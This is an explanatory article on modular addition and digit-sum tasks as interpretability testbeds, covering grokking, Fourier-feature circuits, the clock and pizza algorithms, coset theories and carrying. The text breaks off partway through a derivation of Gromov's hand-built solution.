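# Modular arithmetic and digit-sum tasks as testbeds for studying what neural networks learn

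## The tasks and why researchers use them

Modular arithmetic is whole-number arithmetic in which counting goes back to zero on reaching a fixed number, called the modulus. With modulus 10, 7 + 5 gives 2, because dividing 12 by 10 leaves a remainder of 2. Hours on a clock work the same way with modulus 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a paper on how networks handle such sums, gives the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1.

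Researchers train small neural networks on these sums to find out what a network learns from examples. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs match the examples. Sums with a modulus suit this purpose because anyone can write down the rule that the weights should contain, which nobody can do for most tasks, such as recognising a face or continuing a sentence.

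### The last-digit table

With modulus 10, the whole task fits in one table. The row gives the first digit, the column gives the second, and the cell holds the last digit of their sum.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
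| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **7** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **8** | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **9** | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In the table for addition modulo 10, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the left, with the leftmost digit moved to the right end. A network could memorize the hundred cells individually or learn the shift. Either would let it reproduce the cells it had trained on, but only the shift would let it fill in a missing one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls modular addition the "canonical toy world" and draws the same contrast between a table of p² entries, where p is the modulus, and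 one shared operation.

Researchers usually pose the task as classification. The network receives two numbers and assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the network's output. With modulus p, there are p possible answers. Wrong answers count equally, however close they are to the correct one. With modulus 10, for example, 3 is as wrong as 8 when the correct answer is 2.

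### Symbols and pictures

In the symbol version, each number is a separate token with no internal structure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on equations made of these tokens and compared the task to solving a Sudoku. The networks never received decimal notation, so they could learn about the number 7 only from the equations containing it.

A network given only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish multiplication of the numbers 1 to 10 modulo 11 from the last-digit addition in the table above. Modulo 11, each of these numbers is a power of 2 (8 is 2³, and 5 is 2⁴, because 16 leaves 5). Multiplying two of them adds their exponents, which wrap around at 10, so 8 × 5 leaves 7, which is 2⁷. Renaming every number by its exponent therefore turns the multiplication table into the last-digit table. Power and colleagues point out that the same equivalence holds for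 prime moduli in general. In the symbol version, "learning addition" therefore means learning a cyclic pattern, which need not involve any notion of quantity.

Ten is a small modulus for this kind of work. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 113, and Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, used 59, 97 and 113. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, chose 67. They say there is nothing special about that number, but a much smaller one makes the task trivial and a much larger one makes the pictures hard to read.

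In the image version, the digits are handwritten and nearly always come from MNIST, a dataset from the 1990s. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high school students. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that many regard MNIST as too easy for current research, and Yadav and Bottou measured an error rate of about 0.8% for a variant of LeNet5, a network design from the 1990s. This low error rate is useful for studying arithmetic because misread digits should cause few wrong sums. A network that read digits this well and added perfectly would get about 98.4% of sums of two digits right if its two reading errors were independent, so a much lower figure suggests that the network has problems beyond reading the handwriting.

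In *Performing Arithmetic Using a Neural Network Trained on Digit Permutation Pairs*, Bloice, Roth and Holzinger (2019) joined two MNIST digits side by side into one image and gave the network the sum as the only label. The network was not told that the image contained two digits. *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2019) keeps the two images separate. Two copies of one encoder turn each image into an internal code, a readout turns the two codes into an answer, and the whole system trains together on the sum. The MNIST-Addition benchmark, which *Convex and Bilevel Optimization for Neuro-Symbolic Inference and Learning* (2024) uses, follows the same principle. All these experiments predict the full sum, not its last digit.

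### What makes it a good testbed

Researchers can list every possible input, since there are only 100 pairs with modulus 10 and 113 × 113 = 12,769 with modulus 113. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the modulus-113 pairs and tested on all the rest, roughly 8,900, so their test accuracy covers every unseen pair, whereas most machine learning research can test only a sample. The image version keeps only part of this advantage, because researchers can list the pairs of digits but not every way of writing them.

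The networks also take little compute to train. Power and colleagues mention that a single graphics processor is enough to reproduce their experiments quickly. Pearce and colleagues compare the models to fruit flies in neuroscience because researchers can train thousands of the networks and map every connection. This makes it practical to repeat a run with a different seed (the number that fixes its random choices) to check whether a finding was a fluke.

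Researchers also use these tasks because the rule and its symmetries are known. The answer stays the same if the two inputs are swapped, or if 1 is added to one input and subtracted from the other. Adding 1 to just one input moves the answer by 1. Researchers can check their tools against this known mathematics. For this reason, *Seeing is Believing* (2023) recommends algorithmic datasets for benchmarking methods of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. More recently, *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes controlled algorithmic tasks as a way to compare a network's predictive success with the computation it has learned.

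Each digit appears once in every row of the table, so all ten answers are equally common, and a network that always gives the same answer scores exactly 10%.

The last property is less obvious: one digit alone carries no information about the answer. Suppose that the first digit is 7 and the second is equally likely to be any of the ten. The answer is 3 only if the second digit is 6, it is 4 only if the second digit is 7, and so on round the row. Each answer has exactly one second digit that produces it, so each has probability 1/10, the same as before anyone looked at the 7. In symbols, writing a and b for the inputs and c for an answer:

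P(answer = c, given a) = P(b = c − a, modulo 10) = 1/10 = P(answer = c).

The answer contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information. Both digits are needed to get any of this information, and together they provide all of it.

The plain sum behaves differently, because one digit gives some information about it. Its nineteen possible values, from 0 to 18, are far from equally common. Ten pairs give 9, while only 9 + 9 gives 18. If the first digit is 7, the sum lies between 7 and 16, which rules out nine of the nineteen values. One digit supplies about 0.71 of the 4.03 bits in the plain sum. The gain is easier to see in squared error, the measure on which Bloice and colleagues trained their network. Over the hundred pairs, always guessing 9 gives an average squared error of 16.5, and guessing the first digit plus 4.5 gives 8.25, so a network can halve its error by reading only one digit.

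A network that uses only one of the two input numbers can still predict their sum better than chance, but it can't do the same for the sum's last digit across the full table of input pairs. The last-digit task is therefore useful for finding where a network combines the two inputs. It is also less natural, because most real problems contain many partial clues that let a network improve gradually.

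The calculation assumes the complete table, with all pairs equally frequent. If 7 + 6 is left out of the training set, a first digit of 7 rules out the answer 3 within that set, even though 3 is the correct answer for the missing pair. At modulus 113, with 30% of the pairs used for training, each first number appears with only about 34 of the 113 answers. One input therefore carries a good deal of information about the answers in the training set, but this information does not help with the held-out pairs.

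### Terms for what goes on inside

The symbol version gives the network marks rather than quantities, so the network first looks up each symbol's embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. Nanda and colleagues used 128 numbers per symbol. A hidden layer is a set of values computed between input and output. In the main network of Pearce and colleagues, each of the two inputs selects a list of 24 values. The network adds the two lists entry by entry and replaces every negative value with zero, which gives the 24 values of its hidden layer. It then finds the closest match among the stored lists for the possible answers.

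Embeddings in trained networks often contain Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the input number that repeat with a fixed period. For a digit a and a whole number k, cos(2πka/10) and sin(2πka/10) are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency k is the number of times the point goes round the circle as a runs once through all the remainders. With k = 1, the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart in their usual order, like a clock face with ten hours. With k = 3, each step is 108 degrees, and the digits land on the same ten places in a different order. With k = 5, all the even digits fall on one point and all the odd digits on the opposite one, so the feature records only whether the digit is odd. If the modulus is a prime p, every k from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own point. Circles suit the task because a network can add two numbers by combining their angles, and angles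 wrap around after a full turn just as remainders wrap around at the modulus.

To test whether a network has done more than memorize the table, researchers split the table into a training set and a test set with no pair in common. Coverage is the share of all possible inputs that are in the training set. When the inputs are images of handwritten digits, the test set needs new handwriting as well as new pairs. Bloice and colleagues trained on 90 of the 100 digit pairs and tested on the other ten, using handwriting samples that were not in the training set. Testing the training pairs in new handwriting would have measured only how well the network recognizes digits.

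In grokking, a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues introduced the term after training a network on half of a modular arithmetic table. The network fitted that half within a thousand training steps but needed close to a million to get the other half right.

How the table is split into training and test sets can decide whether the network generalizes at all. A random split often puts 5 + 7 in the training set and 7 + 5 in the test set, so a test pair described as "unseen" may have been seen in reverse order. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained on half the table for modulus 97, kept each pair in the same set as its reverse, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low across ten seeds. Part of the reason may be that the training set had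 fewer distinct sums. If a + b and b + a count as one sum, a random half of the table contains about three quarters of the distinct sums, while a half that keeps reversed pairs together contains only half of them. This can't fully explain the result, because the random 30% of the table that was enough for Nanda and colleagues also contains only about half of the distinct sums, though they used a different modulus and a different network.

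A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the first digit, from a network's internal activity. Probes can mislead. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) gave each half of a network one MNIST digit and found that a retrained readout could recognise the digit very well even when the weights before it were random. The activity still held most of the image, and the readout itself learned to recognise the digit. They had to force the activity through a bottleneck of five units to get a meaningful measurement.

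An intervention deliberately changes a network's internal activity to test whether the output changes as predicted. When Nanda and colleagues removed the few frequencies they believed their network relied on, accuracy fell to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. Showing that a network uses information requires an intervention, because a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

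### What "learned structure" can mean

Researchers who report that a network has learned the structure of the task may mean different things. Some mean the geometry of its codes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) starts from a theory that a network with 97 equally common answers should spread its codes over 96 dimensions, but finds the codes on circles in two dimensions. Others mean the algorithm, the steps that lead from the codes to an answer. The same circle can in principle serve more than one algorithm, since a network might add the angles of its two inputs or average the two points. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that such variants carry out one common scheme.

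Béna and Goodman study whether each half of the network deals with its own digit, and they call the degree to which it does so specialisation. Tan and colleagues argue that, during training, the weights that produce the answers settle into a circle before the embeddings do, so anyone reporting the step at which "the circle appears" has to say whether they mean the one in those weights or the one in the embeddings.

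Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Pearce and colleagues found a small network that began to generalise and then switched to memorising, but still had periodic embeddings. Anyone who looked only at the geometry of the embeddings would have concluded that the network had learned the rule.

These tasks have little practical value in themselves, and researchers study them for what they might reveal about the systems people use. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that if small networks trained on identical data learned unrelated mechanisms, there would be little hope of finding common patterns in large ones. But a large language model lacks nearly every property that makes these tasks convenient to study. Nobody can list all its inputs, its answers are not equally common, part of an input often gives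 a clue to the answer, and most of what it does has no known rule to compare it with.

A resemblance between the two is therefore weak evidence. A finding transfers if it leads to a correct prediction about a system that nobody built for the purpose, preferably a prediction tested by intervention. The finding might be a mechanism. For example, if a small network uses circles to add, the prediction might be that a language model adding 7 and 5 also uses circles and fails in the expected way when someone removes them. The finding might also be a pattern in training, such as a long delay before success on new examples, or a method that gave the right answer on the small task and still works where no one knows the answer beforehand.

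## What trained networks compute when they add modulo a number

Nanda and colleagues worked out from a trained network's weights how it adds modulo 113. Most later studies of the task build on their account or dispute parts of it.

The network was a transformer, the design behind large language models, but had only one layer. It reads three tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. It looks up an embedding for each token. A step called attention then brings information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign by taking four weighted averages of the embeddings in parallel, with weights that depend on the tokens. The result feeds a hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes its own weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final set of weights turns the 512 outputs into 113 logits.

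Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 steps on the same 30% of the table, with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The network's accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps, a delayed improvement called grokking.

### Adding by rotation

The algorithm they found in the finished network places each number on a circle and adds by turning. For a frequency k, write w for 2πk/113. The embedding supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. The attention step and the hidden layer combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

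cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The left-hand sides are the coordinates of the point you reach by turning through a steps and then through b more. The final weights compare this point with the position of every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. This comparison is easy for a network, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can hold. The first two identities are harder, because they multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Much of the later dispute is about whether and how networks do this multiplication.

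The network runs this procedure at several frequencies and adds up the results. Modulus 10 shows why one frequency is a poor choice. For 7 + 5, the score of an answer c at frequency k is cos(2πk(12 − c)/10):

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.809 | −0.309 | 0.25 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| 3 | 0.809 | −0.309 | 0.25 |
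| 4 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −0.309 | 0.809 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.25 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.25 |
| 9 | −0.309 | 0.809 | 0.25 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, gets the highest score, but its neighbours 1 and 3 come close. The margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, is only 0.191. Frequency 3 has the same margin, but its highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 9. Each frequency gives low scores to the wrong answers that score highest under the other, so averaging the two raises the margin to 0.75. A network could also widen a narrow margin by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

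At modulus 10, the frequencies also differ in which digits they separate. Frequency 5 separates only odd from even, so for 7 + 5 it gives every even answer the same score. Frequencies 2 and 4 depend only on the remainder after division by 5, so they can't separate 2 from 7. Frequencies 1 and 3 separate all ten digits. Frequencies 6 to 9 add nothing, since their cosines repeat those of 4 to 1. Combining frequencies 5 and 2 still singles out the correct digit. For 7 + 5, frequency 5 gives its highest score to the even digits, frequency 2 gives its highest score to 2 and 7, and only 2 is in both groups. With each frequency at half weight, the margin is 0.345.

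### Checking the account against the weights

Modulus 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding had appreciable strength at only six of them, and that the later parts of the network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An embedding with no periodic structure would spread its strength over all 56.

They then examined the weights from the hidden layer to the logits, a 113-by-512 grid of numbers. If the network uses the third identity, this grid should be made up of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies. Those patterns reproduced the grid with an error below 0.55% of its overall size. The first two identities also imply what the hidden layer should feed into each pattern. For the cosine at frequency 42, it should be some multiple of cos(wa) cos(wb) minus the same multiple of sin(wa) sin(wb). They measured multiples of 64.6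 and 68.5. Across the ten patterns, the predicted form accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

A formula built from waves of one frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the behaviour of each of 433 of the 512 neurons. The other 79 fit less well. Two of the four attention averages also approximately computed such products, and the other two mainly strengthened the signal from the embeddings.

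To check that the network uses these waves, Nanda and colleagues altered its computation and measured the loss. The loss is zero when the network gives the right answer all the probability and about 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly over 113 answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Removing the ten patterns from the hidden layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than spreading the probability evenly. Compared with the intact network, the loss was only 3% higher when they replaced the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas, and 77% lower when they kept only the parts of the formulas that depend on a + b.

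The simplified network probably beats the original because the original still contained remnants of what it had memorised, and the simplification left them out. There was almost nothing left to improve, though, so the 77% improvement is weaker evidence than the collapse to 5.27.

### Looking back through training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to track the network's progress through earlier stages of training. The first is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the logits, which falls as the rotation algorithm develops. The second is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on them.

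These measures divide the run into three phases and show that the sudden success on unseen pairs came at the end of a gradual process. During memorisation, up to step 1,400, the network learned its training pairs without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, from step 1,400 to step 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. During cleanup, up to about step 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped only in this phase.

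*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, reports that researchers typically work in the same order, deriving a measure of progress from the finished network and then applying it to earlier checkpoints. This limits the measure's use as a warning, because nobody could have tracked the five frequencies during the run without knowing which five they would be. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

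A full account of one network, backed by interventions, establishes how that network works and proves that ordinary training can find an algorithm nobody programmed. It can't show how often training finds that algorithm, or whether training would find a different one in a slightly different network. Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results for other depths, prime moduli and fractions of the data used for training, but their analysis took a great deal of manual work, which limits how many networks anyone can study so closely. Within months, another group changed one component and got a network that didn't fit Nanda and colleagues' account.

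### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so it always weighted both numbers equally. Both kinds represented the numbers as points on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but they seemed to use the circles differently.

On a clock face with ten hours, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. To compute 7 + 5, the clock algorithm, the group's name for the method of Nanda and colleagues, adds the angles. The total is 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the position of 2. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 216 degrees, 0.81 of the way from the centre to the rim. Twice 216 is also 432, so the midpoint's direction gives the same answer. All pairs with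 the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the wedges around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

The algorithms need different operations. Finding a midpoint takes only addition. Doubling the angle can be done with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons that cut off at zero can easily produce absolute values. The clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs' coordinates. Attention provides a way to do that because its weights depend on the tokens, but a network with constant attention can't multiply them this way.

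The pizza algorithm has a weak spot. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. When they sit opposite each other, the factor is zero. At modulus 10 and frequency 1, the midpoints of 7 + 2, 8 + 3 and 9 + 4 all fall on the centre, although the answers are 9, 1 and 3. This gives researchers a way to tell the two algorithms apart: in a pizza network the score of the right answer should depend on a − b, and in a clock network it should not.

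The group turned this into a measure, called distance irrelevance, that runs from 0 (the score depends entirely on a − b) to 1. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, tests whether small changes to the two embeddings affect the logits in the same way, as they should if the network only adds the embeddings. The constant-attention network scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%. When the group cut the embeddings down to a single circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, with accuracy dropping to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the ordinary network got 100%.

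The constant-attention network also had a partial remedy for its weak spot. Each of its three main circles had a second circle at twice the frequency, whose score for c was −cos(wc − 2wa) when the inputs were opposite each other. For 7 + 2 at modulus 10, the score peaks at the correct answer, 9. The finished network made little use of these extra circles. The group guesses that they helped early in training and that weight decay later weakened them.

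The same group built networks between the two types by blending constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. The algorithm switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp point, which came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention in wider networks. These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, and most networks' embeddings did not. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% passed the group's test for circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others had embeddings along lines or in more complicated curves, which the group left for later study.

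Most of the networks may still use waves despite the low shares. The test required each of the four largest components of the embedding to match a single wave almost perfectly, and a network that mixes two frequencies in one component can fail it. Still, the clock algorithm describes only a minority of the networks in this experiment.

### Representations, cosets and a common template

Addition modulo a number is an example of a group, a set of things that combine in pairs according to certain rules. The reorderings of a list form another group, in which the order of combination matters. McCracken and colleagues describe researchers' attempts to find one account that covers all groups. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that a network represents each element of the group as a matrix and combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. For addition modulo a number, these matrices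 are rotations, so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) then reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found that they instead sorted elements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. At modulus 10, for example, the even digits and the odd digits form one set of cosets, and the pairs {0, 5}, {1, 6}, {2, 7}, {3, 8} and {4, 9} form another. McCracken and colleagues say that this refuted the claim that the matrix account is universal, but they are not neutral, since their own theory builds on cosets.

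Cosets fit well with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us add modulo 10 by adding modulo 2 and modulo 5 separately and then finding the one digit that matches both results, as in the 7 + 5 example above with frequencies 5 and 2. However, a prime modulus has no useful cosets, and networks learn to add modulo a prime just as well.

McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the idea to an approximate coset, which is a run of neighbours on the circle of some frequency. Suppose one neuron works at frequency 1 and fires when the answer is near 2 on that circle, which means 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. At frequency 3 the digits are in the order 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3, so a second neuron centred on 2 fires for 8, 5, 2, 9 or 6. The only digit in both runs is 2. On this account, a network narrows down the answer with several overlapping runs, and the frequencies don't have to divide the modulus.

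The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the network picks m frequencies at random and adds up the cosines with equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every rival by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus and ln is the natural logarithm. At modulus 113, six frequencies are enough for a lead of a tenth of the top score with 90% probability. At a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. The five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues are in the right range, and when McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

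Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding are an exception because they use every available frequency, as in the closed-form solution that Gromov (2023) had written down. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues were the first to report how to cause this change, and they say they don't know why it happens.

McCracken and colleagues also disagree with Nanda and colleagues about the first hidden layer. In McCracken and colleagues' networks, the input to most first-layer neurons was a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. Networks without attention stayed at 100% accuracy when each neuron was replaced with a fitted wave, but the later layers of transformers also needed products. The disagreement may come partly from where each group measured. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, while McCracken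 and colleagues fitted the inputs. The neurons cut off their input at zero, which creates products of the two waves even when the input is only their sum.

The approximate-coset account unifies the clock and the pizza partly because it requires only a few frequencies and neurons that pick out runs of neighbours, which both have. McCracken and colleagues accept this and compare their template to a search procedure that two programmers can implement with different data structures, so the template leaves open whether the implementations differ. They tested only addition modulo a number, relied on the work of Stander and colleagues for reorderings, and left the many groups in between as a conjecture.

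### Whether clock and pizza really differ

Several of the same researchers addressed the open question in a December 2025 paper. In it, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention use the same algorithm, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument starts from neurons whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If both waves have the same phase (they peak at the same value), all the neurons of one frequency can hold only the sum of the two points on the circle. The sums for all pairs fill a disc, which is the pizza. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons hold both points separately, and the plot is a torus, or ring doughnut. Neither case produces the clock's single circle, which requires multiplying waves in a by waves in b.

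Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked which case occurs. They downloaded the two trained networks that *The Clock and the Pizza* had presented as typical and found the same flat disc in both, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation. They also trained hundreds of new networks at modulus 59 and recorded which input pair (a, b) made each neuron fire most strongly. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs clustered near a = b, as the pizza account predicts. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side rather than added together formed the torus.

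This is good evidence that the first hidden layer looks much the same in both kinds of transformer. The claim that the whole computation is the same has weaker support, and results in the paper's appendix count against it. There the researchers apply the two older measures and compare the results with a statistic that is zero when two collections of networks have the same distribution. Constant and ordinary attention differ by only about 0.02 to 0.03 for the location of the neurons' peaks, but by 0.21 for distance irrelevance. For gradient symmetricity they differ by 0.775, which the paper's table labels a "very strong difference" although the text beside it calls the distance small. The researchers also found that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention do respond to products, which they interpret as attention acting as a weak extra non-linear step.

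Networks with ordinary attention may mostly do what pizza networks do, with a varying amount of multiplication added. This reading fits both papers, and *The Clock and the Pizza* had already suggested that such hybrids exist. The pure clock may well be rare in these small transformers, but the two designs still produce measurably different networks.

### The same circuit in other settings

Two 2026 studies found related circuits in networks that do more than add two symbols, but their results tend to support opposite sides of this dispute.

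In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. It trained on 90% of the pairs, and each pair and its reverse were either both in the training set or both held out.

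With one fixed picture per letter, the model grokked, and it relied on frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Kim and colleagues found waves inside the attention step that depended on one number at a time. These had largely disappeared in the input to the next layer, where products such as cos(wa) sin(wb) dominated, with the signs that the addition identities require. The identities explained between 87% and 96% of the variation in the directions tested. The products were present before the hidden layer's non-linear step, so attention must have done the multiplying. This is characteristic of the clock, and it occurred in a type of trained network that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not study. However, the evidence comes from fitted waves, and Kim and colleagues did not test this part by removing frequencies.

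With 256 different handwritten pictures per letter, the same design never generalised, even when made wider. Kim and colleagues then added a layer before the attention step. This layer sorted the pictures into clusters by letter, and the model reached 94% on unseen pairs. The model seems to have needed a separate stage to recognise the letters before it could add.

They did intervene on this second model, swapping the half-finished answer for a noisy picture of a wrong letter partway through the 50 drawing steps. The model could correct the letter if the swap came early, but from step 20 on it always cleaned up the wrong letter instead. The waves in its hidden layer faded at about the same time. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, when the waves broke down predicted quite well when correction would fail (R² = 0.84, where 1 would be perfect). The model thus appears to do the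 sum early and spend the remaining steps drawing the answer.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested whether a network can reuse an addition circuit. Their two-layer transformer read short sequences that assigned values to some of twelve letters, then computed a sum modulo 59, such as b + 19 after b = 17. They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 after c = 1. They also barred certain letters from certain positions in the training sums. The network got 99.4% of the withheld sums right, and 99.6% of the sums with letters in new positions.

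The network first looked up the values, then added them. The first layer linked each value to the letter in front of it, and the second fetched the values needed for the sum. By the hidden layer, it made little difference whether the question had contained numbers or letters. To test this, Exoo and colleagues isolated the final part of the network and fed it every pair of numbers directly. It got 99.94% of them right.

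The input to that hidden layer was almost exactly the sum of two vectors, one for each number. This resembles the pizza algorithm more than the clock, even though the network had ordinary attention, which fits the account by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. Exoo and colleagues did not apply the measures that separate the two algorithms, and they analyzed only one training run in detail. A second run showed the same jumps in accuracy at different times, and its late difficulty involved a different letter.

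### Columns and carries

Ordinary addition of long numbers also combines addition modulo 10 with carrying. In 47 + 85, the units digit is 7 + 5 modulo 10, which is 2. The tens digit is 4 + 8 + 1 modulo 10, which is 3, where the 1 is carried from the units. A small transformer that learns such sums has to handle both the column sums and the carries.

Adding two digits by rotating around a circle of ten gives the last digit of their sum but not the carry. Both 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 land on 2, for example, but only 7 + 5 produces a carry. The carry depends on whether the sum reaches 10, which can't be determined from the final position on the circle. A network that adds columns this way therefore needs a second mechanism that computes the carry from the digits themselves.

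Carries also link the columns. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 add up to less than 9 and never produce a carry, and 45 add up to 10 or more and always do. The other ten add up to exactly 9 and produce a carry only if one arrives from the right. In 555 + 445, the units add up to 10 and the other two columns each add up to 9, so the carry from the units passes through every column and the answer is 1,000. A network that writes its answer from left to right has to work out the whole chain of carries before it produces the first digit.

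Random test questions are a poor check on whether a network has learned to carry correctly. A network that ignored carries altogether would still get the tens digit right in 55% of sums. If it worked out each carry from only the next column to the right, it would get a digit wrong only when that column adds up to 9 and itself receives a carry, which happens less than 5% of the time for any given digit. Its average score would be high, and only questions with long runs of columns that add up to 9 would reveal the shortcut.

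## What can be proved about the learned solution

Analysing a trained network shows that it stores numbers as waves, but not why training produces waves. The task doesn't require them. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with two neurons for each cell of the addition table, or 200 neurons for modulus 10. It gets every sum right, and its weights favour no frequency. Theorists therefore look for a quantity that training improves and on which a network that uses waves scores better than a lookup table.

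Most of the proofs concern one simplified network with a single hidden layer and no attention. Each of the two input numbers, a and b, is encoded as a one-hot list of p entries, in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. A neuron therefore has 3p weights: one for each value of a, one for each value of b and one for each possible answer. It adds its weights for the given a and b, squares the sum and multiplies the result by its weight for each answer. Squaring replaces the usual cut-off at zero because it keeps the algebra manageable.

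### A solution written down by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that solve the task. Pick a frequency k, write θ for 2πk/p, and pick two phases φ₁ and φ₂, which shift the waves sideways. The neuron computes

(cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂))²

and its output weight for answer c is cos(θc + φ₁ + φ₂).

The square matters because (x + y)² contains 2xy, which supplies the multiplication that rotation needs. Writing A for θa + φ₁ and B for θb + φ₂, the square equals

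1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Multiplying each part by the output weight gives nine waves:

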